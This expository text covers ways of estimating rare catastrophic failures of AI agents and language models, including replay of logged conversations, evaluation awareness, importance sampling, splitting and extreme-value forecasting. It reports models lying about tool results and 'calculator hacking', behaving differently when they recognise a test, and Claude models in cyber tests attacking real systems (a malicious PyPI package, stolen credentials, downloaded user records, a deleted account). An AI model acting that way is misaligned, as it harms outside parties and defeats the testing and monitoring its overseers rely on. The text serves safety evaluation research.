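Every method in this section depends on people recognizing a catastrophe that they, like the AI, have not seen. These people may be analysts, contractors, mentors, or whoever writes a set of principles. They can do this well when the danger resembles something they understand, as the contractors understood cliffs, but they can also misjudge a danger they have thought of, as TeGenero did with TGN1412.

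Training against a judge removes only the failures the judge can detect. Suppose nine out of ten fatal deletions involve a volume marked as the only copy, and the tenth involves a volume whose duplicate is corrupted in a way the transcripts don't show. A judge who reads the transcripts will catch the first kind and approve the second. Training could then reduce the risk from one in 1,000 deletions to one in 10,000. But if the same judge scores the final test, it will show zero catastrophes, because the judge will approve every fatal deletion that remains.

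A simulator helps judges recognize a dangerous action only if it shows the consequence. If the simulated server includes corrupted duplicates and the transcript continues until someone tries to restore the data, even an inexperienced judge will notice the loss. But no judge, however careful, will see a problem if the simulator treats every duplicate as good.

The problem gets harder as the agent becomes more capable than the judge. Christiano warned that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, and proposed that the judge should be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training. Rahtz and colleagues raise the same concern about an AI that tampers with its own reward signal in ways people cannot recognize. A stronger team would catch more dangerous actions, but its AI members could miss the same dangers the agent misses,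 especially if they were built from the same model.

Judges can also be told to treat an action as dangerous when they are unsure about it. Ziegler and colleagues did this during training by counting every example labeled "Unsure" as an injury. This protects against dangers the judge suspects, but it causes more false alarms. It also doesn't protect against a dangerous action that the judge is confident is safe. A company can measure how often a judge makes this mistake with known dangers by destroying backups on disposable servers, mixing those transcripts with harmless ones, and counting how many of the destructive ones the judge approves. It can't do the same for a kind of catastrophe that nobody has imagined, because nobody would know what to put in the transcripts.

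## Replaying logged conversations with a new model

A judge can recognize that deleting the only backup would be a disaster, but can't predict how often a new agent will try to do it. If the agent is a language model, the company can find out by giving it old alerts from the log as if they had just arrived. The model writes a response to each alert, but nobody carries it out.

### Covering contexts instead of actions

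Importance sampling is useful when the log is the only source of information about an action's outcome. A hospital can easily work out which drug a new policy would have prescribed, but not how the patient would have responded to it. Many failures of language models are easier to study because the failure is in the response itself. If a chatbot claims to have searched the web when it didn't, a grader can see this from the conversation. Researchers can therefore generate the new model's response to each of *n* logged contexts and estimate its rate of misbehavior as

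(1/*n*) × [*g*(*x*₁, *a*₁) + … + *g*(*x*ₙ, *a*ₙ)]

Here *a* is the new model's response to context *x*, and *g* is 1 if the grader finds misbehavior and 0 if not. The formula doesn't use weights or the old model's propensities. In a replay of Log 1, the target policy would choose deletion about 10,000 times, even though the old policy never did.

Replay needs a log that includes the kinds of situations the new model will meet. This condition is similar to positivity but applies to contexts, and replay doesn't need positivity for actions. The log may not include these situations, because people give harder tasks to a more capable model and an agent's own actions create new situations.

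The consequences of the new actions also remain unknown. The company would learn that its new agent deletes a volume in 10% of alerts, but not how many of those 10,000 volumes held the only copy of their data. To find out, it would have to investigate each volume or carry out the deletions on a faithful copy of its servers.

### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested replay on a large scale at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method has five steps.

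1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the AI grader that detects each kind, and calculate how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
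5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All of these users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

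The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts six weeks later. By then GPT-5.4 was already in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, the actual rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed the tests, so they could not show any change. Across all 20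 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviors are more than 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

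Replay was more accurate than that simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows two of replay's successes and two of its failures, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
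| Stating as fact something its own reasoning had rejected | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something. The misbehavior is minor, but the forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. The forecast also predicted a large fall when the rate tripled, so anyone relying on it would have been wrongly reassured.

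Replay did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But the developer cannot tell before release which categories these are. If the replay forecast differs from the old rate, the new model may behave differently or the replay may be wrong.

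The search for new kinds of misbehavior has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their automated search would have caught it before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior.

### Changed contexts and unfaithful replays

A forecast can be wrong because the new model meets different conversations or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. The researchers separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. Let *F* be the original forecast, from GPT-5.2's conversations, *R* the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and *A* the actual rate. Then

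*A*/*F* = (*R*/*F*) × (*A*/*R*)

*R*/*F* measures the effect of changed contexts, because *R* and *F* are measured with the same model and replay system. *A*/*R* measures how unfaithful the replay is, because the conversations behind *A* and *R* come from the same deployment.

Unfaithful replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspected the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. The two errors can also partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even if the replay was unfaithful.

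Developers can check for this problem before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with what it actually did. They can't check for changed contexts this way, because the new model's conversations don't exist yet. Using the most recent conversations may help, since rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. But all four models were chatbots with similar uses, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that forecasts would stay accurate if a model could suddenly do much more, such as when a disk agent first gets administrator access.

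Agents are harder to replay because their actions change what they see next. The original servers and files may also have changed since the log was recorded. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict.

The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and judged which was real. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

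A convincing simulation can still miss a consequence, such as the loss of the only backup. The original session is also less helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one, as it does when it takes a dangerous new action.

### The detection threshold

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior must be for their search to find it. They assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A behavior expected to appear about 20 times has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or about 0.003% (one in 35,000). They predicted that GPT-5.4's real conversations would contain no new kind of misbehavior above this rate, and they found none.

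One in 35,000 is very frequent for a catastrophe. A service that writes 100 million responses a day could produce more than 2,800 such failures daily and still be just below the threshold. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a million would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one example. Meeting the same standard as before would take 200 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it with weights, but this helps only if the log contains the situations that trigger the failure.

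### When a model recognizes a test

Test results predict real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. It may not if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a disk agent never deletes a volume in a test it recognizes but deletes one in 10% of real alerts. Even a million such tests without a deletion would not reveal the real risk. This is a failure of context coverage, because every test has a feature that real alerts lack.

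Replays of real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented tests do. To check this, Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones.

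In that experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A forecast requires a new model to continue a conversation that another model began, and the new model may be able to tell this from the earlier replies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that conversations looked more or less like tests depending on which model had written them. The original model's influence remained even after different models rewrote up to nine of the last messages. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are more reassuring. GPT-5.4 did continue another model's conversations, and its reasoning mentioned being in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replayed responses, compared with 2.2 in real use.

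However, a model's written reasoning may not show everything. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. The translations showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of destructive actions, such as deleting important files, they showed these signs 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test in its reasoning. The translations can be wrong, so these figures are rough. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use. In the tests by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, the newest model from each of three leading developers did this better than its predecessors.

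In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind found in tests that its Gemini model took fewer unethical actions when its reasoning described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more when it described the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The team did not show that these descriptions caused the behavior, but it concluded that such tests often give neither a lower nor an upper limit on real misbehavior. People often assume that they give at least a lower limit, because they expect a model to behave better when it recognizes a test.

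### Tests that reached real systems

A model is dangerous if it treats real surroundings as a harmless simulation. Claude models did this in four sets of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

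Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. The testers had meant all these failures to be simulated, but they were enacted.

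Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures than to misbehavior, because the models' reasoning often referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, it instead described the behavior as reckless and the reasoning as biased toward finishing the task. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, and Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

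The investigators reached this conclusion partly by replaying transcripts. They returned to a point in a transcript, changed the evidence the model saw and ran the model again from there. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 took any action against the real company's system in these replays, including just reading its pages.

| Change to the transcript | Runs with action against the real company |
|---|---|
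| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Instruction from the user that access was prohibited | 0% |

Evidence that the target was real had almost no effect on attacks, but evidence that they were unauthorized reduced them sharply. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A log alone could not have shown this, because it records what the model did in only one version of the situation.

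The investigators also ran newer models from points just before the harmful actions. Claude Mythos 5.1 usually backed away. Claude Opus 5 did so every time in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in the transcript from the internal research model. Anthropic cautions that these replays may not be a reliable guide, because the new model takes only one turn and starts from another model's actions, in the middle of an attack it might never have begun.

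Anthropic therefore also built simulated versions of the tests and ran them from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say how often they would do the same on the real internet.

Anthropic had not predicted the incidents from its pre-release checks. None of its earlier cybersecurity tests had combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Replaying ordinary conversations would probably not have helped either, since few users ask a chatbot to break into a computer and then leave it to work for ten hours or more.

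Graders can also make the same mistake as the model. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript with the model's reasoning included, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. OpenAI's graders for deception also read the model's reasoning. This often helps them, because the reasoning may reveal that a statement is a lie, but the model's excuses can also mislead them.

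According to Anthropic, isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented these four incidents. But developers do not always want complete isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized actions in that test too.

The danger grows with the size of the test. Testers need many runs to see rare failures, and they often remove safeguards that would hide the model's behavior. Suppose the disk company replays a million alerts on a copy of its servers and the new agent carries out 100,000 deletions. About 100 deletions will destroy a simulated backup, which is enough to estimate the risk well. If the copy is mistakenly still connected to the real storage, the same test will destroy about 100 real backups.

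## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, replaying a million will probably not produce an example. Researchers have tried two ways to estimate such small probabilities. One is to make the failure more common during the test, then correct the estimate for that change. The other is to extrapolate from lesser events, such as the failures of weaker agents or requests that bring a model slightly closer to failing.

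### Sampling from a model that fails more often

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests from a public test set. For each request, they took one response in which the model always chose the most likely next token, then 10,000 randomly sampled responses. Another model judged which responses were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

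| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests. But the judge can't have made mistakes that often with every model, because the figure for Olmo was only 17.9%.

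Drawing 10,000 responses to every request is too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling.

1. Shift the model toward harmful responses by adjusting its internal activity.
2. Draw responses from the shifted model and judge them.
3. Weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the shifted one. Then average over all responses, counting harmless ones as zero.

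Suppose the shifted model gives a harmful response half the time, and each harmful response is 5,000 times as likely from the shifted model as from the original. About 250 of 500 responses from the shifted model will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original model is then 250/(500 × 5,000), or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 responses came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

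As with any importance sampling, the shifted model must be able to produce every harmful response that the original could. Angell and colleagues made sure of this by mixing the two models. At each token, the sampler uses

(1 − α) × (shifted model's probability) + α × (original model's probability)

With α above zero, every token that the original model might choose keeps some chance of appearing, and no single token can have a weight above 1/α. The limit for a whole response is much looser because the weights multiply. If α is 0.5, a response of 100 tokens could have a weight of about 10³⁰. The researchers therefore also let the shifted model influence only the beginning of a response and had the original model finish it. If that beginning is ten tokens long, the weight can't exceed about 1,000.

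This method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The comparison gives little evidence of the method's accuracy at much smaller probabilities, because the ordinary estimates came from only 10,000 responses per request. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, and the researchers tested it only on single responses from fairly small models.

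In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of this kind with a much larger set of ordinary responses. They drew a billion responses to 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and looked for seven harmless stand-ins for bad behavior, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They tested the methods on 21 combinations of a prompt and a behavior. In the rarest, the behavior occurred about once in 100,000 responses. No method both used little compute and produced the behavior in the same forms as the original model. Shifting the model's internal activity made the behavior common enough to study in only 12 of the 21 cases.

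Among the methods that needed little compute, the best used written instructions to bring out the behavior. Their estimates, each from 960 responses, were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Training a model on genuine examples reduced the typical error to a factor of about four, but required about four million runs. Most of the poor estimates were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A sampler can miss the ordinary versions of the behavior and produce strange ones that the original model would almost never produce. These have tiny weights, so the estimate is too low even though the sample is full of examples.

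### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a shifted model. It needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, and it divides the path to failure into stages. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are increasing thresholds, and reaching the last one, *L*ₖ, counts as failure, then

P(failure) = P(score ≥ *L*₁) × P(score ≥ *L*₂ given score ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(score ≥ *L*ₖ given score ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁)

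A one-in-a-million failure can require six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance of happening, and testers can estimate a one-in-ten chance from a few hundred runs.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built a version called RARETRAP that needs only a model's prompts and responses. They applied it to repetitive responses and to responses of at least 20,000 tokens, both of which waste computing power. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces a response that long.

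1. They ran the model on 1,000 random prompts and found the length that a tenth of the responses reached, which was 878 tokens.
2. They kept the prompts that had produced this longest tenth and made small random changes to them. If a changed prompt led to a response below 878 tokens, they went back to the previous prompt. This gave them a new set of 1,000.
3. They repeated the process, which raised the threshold to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118.
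4. In the fourth set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so they stopped.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. Making this estimate took 3,700 responses, and ordinary sampling would have found only about one example in that many.

In four comparisons, RARETRAP's average estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling, but only for events common enough for ordinary sampling to measure. The prompts were unlike anything users would write, because the researchers built them from random points in another model's representation of words. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Using a different model to build the prompts changed some estimates by up to about a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the results to compare models on the same prompts, not to predict how often users will see the behavior.

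Length makes a good score because a response must pass 10,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. For the disk agent, testers might count how many copies of a volume's data the agent has destroyed. This would work if the agent destroys copies one at a time. But if the main danger is a command that erases every copy at once, losing one copy may be only weakly related to running that command. Most tests would then miss the main danger, even if their estimates were right on average.

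### When an overestimate is preferable

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. The rare event is the model choosing a particular next token. The score is how far that token is ahead of the strongest alternative, and it is negative when the token is behind. The researchers tested the method on three small models with one, two and four layers. They studied tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and could check their estimates against results from about four billion random inputs.

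Methods that searched for suitable input text often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The strongest alternative to splitting was a method that recombined parts of the model's activity from different inputs. It avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token and some of its estimates were far too low.

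Which method was better depended on the cost of each kind of error. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting usually did better. When underestimates counted much more, the method that estimated too high did better. One of the scoring formulas used in the comparison is

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1

where *q* is the true probability and *p* the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4.

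Penalizing underestimates more than overestimates makes sense for catastrophes. Suppose a company will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, but its agent's true risk is 1 in 2,000. An estimate ten times too low, 1 in 20,000, would lead the company to approve a dangerous agent. Estimates ten times too high would lead it to reject some safe agents, which is expensive but reversible. However, the overestimates were only a tendency on three small models, so they don't provide a guaranteed upper limit on the risk.

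### Estimating without running the model

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without test runs. They work at the Alignment Research Center, and one of them, Paul Christiano, proposed the adversary that plays the part of the environment. Their method starts from a known bell-shaped distribution of inputs. It calculates the average and spread of the activity in the network's first layer, how the units vary together, and sometimes finer details of the distribution's shape. It then uses these figures to calculate the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the output.

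On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, this calculation outperformed sampling that used the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. This is promising for safety because a calculation based on the network itself might account for a rare trigger that no test includes.

So far, the method applies to simple networks with random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation does not assume, and nobody has a formula for the requests people send to a chatbot. The researchers hope developers can eventually use such estimates during training to make catastrophic failures much less likely.

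### Learning from weaker agents

Robotics researchers had already extrapolated from lesser events. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling. After 300,000 practice runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than the robot had in training.

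The robot had fallen much more often early in training, and the researchers used records from that period to train a network that predicts the chance of a fall from the starting position and the stage of training. To find a failure in the finished robot, they drew many starting positions at random and ran the robot from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall.

| Way of choosing starting positions | Typical number of runs to find a fall |
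|---|---|
| At random | 110,000 |
| Positions that caused falls in training, most recent first | 10,000 |
| Positions that the network predicts are dangerous | 33 |

In a driving simulator, the same method found crashes in about five runs instead of 1,000. The researchers could also estimate the failure rate by testing dangerous-looking positions more often and correcting for this with importance weights. This can work well even when the predictions are inaccurate. For example, if the network overestimates every risk by the same factor, the choice of positions stays the same.

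*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of testing beyond the starting position. Its program controlled the agent's surroundings at every step, for example by choosing how nearby cars behaved, and learned which choices led to failure. In a simple grid world where the agent failed about 0.4% of the time, the program estimated the failure rate from 552 runs, while ordinary sampling needed 19,306.

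Uesato and colleagues warn that their method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures are very different from the earlier ones. For example, a robot early in training might fall because of poor balance. Further training might fix its balance but leave a rare fault in the software that handles turning. The network would then select test positions that challenge the robot's balance, where the finished robot is safe. The method also needs many earlier failures, so for serious dangers it depends on a simulator.

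### Extending a line from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for forecasting failures from tests in which none occur. A single response shows only whether the model failed that time, but each request also has a probability of leading to failure, which researchers can measure even when it is tiny. If the failure is writing a specific dangerous sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. The forecast has four steps.

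1. Find the probability of failure, *p*, for every request in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a risk score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests. The score that one request in 100,000 exceeds is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests.

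Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, which appears as a straight line on this plot.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues in a straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

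| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest one among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Some errors were so large that the average across all the tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

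In most of these tests, failure meant writing one specific sentence. In a more realistic test, any response containing a key piece of information counted as a failure. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed more often than not.

A failure can be likely overall even when the riskiest request is unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they tested 1,000 requests.

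### Risky requests that the test lacks

The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same source as those the model will receive in use. Even when they do, a small test may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind. In the example above, suppose one request in 50,000 belongs to a special kind that makes the model fail 30% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast for 100,000 requests stays at 1.7%. But 100,000 requests will contain two of them on average, with an 86% chance of at least one.

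Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can also fail on real conversations. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times lower than the actual probability for the riskiest of 2,050 other prompts.

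These results are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues, who generated all the requests for each substance by giving a model the same instruction. Such requests probably contain fewer unusual kinds than real conversations do. Schwarzer and Niekum also showed that when the highest scores follow a straight line, the usual way of fitting it tends to make forecasts slightly too high. This may be why only a third of the earlier forecasts were too low. Even if forecasts usually err on the safe side for one source of requests, they may not for another.

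A better formula can't solve this problem if common requests carry little information about rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. They randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test group and a large deployment group, and used the small group to forecast the highest risks in the large one. They trained the model to reduce the forecast's error, and repeated this with new splits. During training, they blocked the part of each training signal that would have raised an input's risk.

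In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult, but about 0.3% were attacks that a program had optimized to extract the password. A test group of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment group of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecasts for new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training against leaks made the password about as safe but reduced the error by a factor of less than six.

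A model with predictable failures isn't necessarily safe. When the researchers removed the protection against raising risks and kept the same split throughout, the forecasts became more accurate, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The risk score covered only the first word of a response, so the trained model could have leaked the password later in the response instead. To check, the researchers generated 8,064 longer responses. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

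This method helps a developer who will need many forecasts about known kinds of input. The developer must still find the dangerous kind first, because the large groups used in training must include examples of it. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer forecasting to importance sampling partly because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Their training at least doesn't require anyone to carry out the failures, since it uses the probability that the model would write a harmful response.

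### Near misses

Engineers have long used near misses, events that almost became accidents, in a similar way. A camera at a road junction can record how narrowly cars avoid each other. Suppose two cars come within one second of colliding once a day, and within half a second once in ten days. If the rate keeps falling tenfold for each half second, a collision should happen about once in 100 days. This estimate is reasonable if most collisions are extreme versions of the near misses, such as when a driver brakes slightly too late. But it would leave out most crashes in which a driver has fallen asleep and doesn't brake at all, because those crashes have few matching near misses.

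In a nuclear power station, a near miss may be one safety system failing while another still works. If the main cooling pump fails once in ten years and the backup fails one time in 1,000, they will fail together about once in 10,000 years. This multiplication resembles splitting, but it assumes the failures are independent. That assumption can be wrong when one event damages several systems, as in 2011, when the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled most of the plant's emergency generators at once.

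The disk company could learn much more from near misses than from its clean record. Suppose staff had to restore five of the 100 volumes deleted in Log 2 from a second copy, and the company's inventory shows that 2% of its volumes have no second copy. If the agent is as likely to make a mistake with these volumes as with any others, the chance that a deletion destroys the only copy is about 5% × 2%, or 1 in 1,000. This estimate matches the true rate, and no catastrophe had to occur to produce it. Even with only five mistakes in 100 deletions, the 95% interval for the risk per deletion is about 0.03% to 0.23%. Using the rule of three, the company could conclude only that the risk was below 3%.

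The estimate depends on that assumption about mistakes. The true risk is lower if staff take more care to label volumes that have no second copy. But the agent may be more likely to delete volumes that nobody has opened for months, which could include most of the only copies. If mistakes are ten times as common with these volumes, the risk is about 1 in 100. The company could check by showing the agent alerts about such volumes on a disposable server and counting how often it tries to delete them. The count of restored volumes may also stop being a good guide to the risk if the company trains the agent to reduce it, just as suppressing extra heartbeats did not save heart patients.

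### What the estimates leave out

An estimate for one set of requests may not apply even to slightly different ones. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of their requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of responding harmfully to one request about spreading hostility toward foreigners. With one of the new wordings, the chance was 19%. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests helped predict the worst risks among the other 70%, but both groups came from the same source. Attackers can keep rewording a request until it works, so they will find the riskiest versions much sooner than ordinary users.

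All these methods also need a way to recognize the failure. If a judge does this, even a perfect sampling method estimates only how often the judge flags a response. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000 and the judge also flags one harmless response in 1,000, the estimate will be about 11 times the true rate. Researchers can find this error by rereading the flagged responses. Harmful responses that the judge approves are harder to find because they are missing from the estimate. Reweighting also doesn't help if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than it would in real use, because the weights correct only for differences between the original and shifted models.

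The most serious gap in these methods is that they can miss a catastrophe whose cause differs from that of the lesser events. Suppose half the lost backups result from wrong labels and half from a change in the storage supplier's date format. The company's tests include many wrong labels, which provide near misses to count, risky alerts to extrapolate from and intermediate stages for splitting, so it may accurately estimate the risk from wrong labels at 1 in 2,000 per deletion. But if the tests omit the new date format, they won't reveal the other half of the risk, and running more of them will only make the company more confident in an estimate that is half the true figure.

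Risks from separate causes add up, so an accurate estimate for one cause is a lower limit on the total. If the risk from wrong labels alone is too high, the company has good reason not to let the agent delete volumes. If that risk is acceptably low, the company still needs some reason to believe that the untested causes are unlikely.
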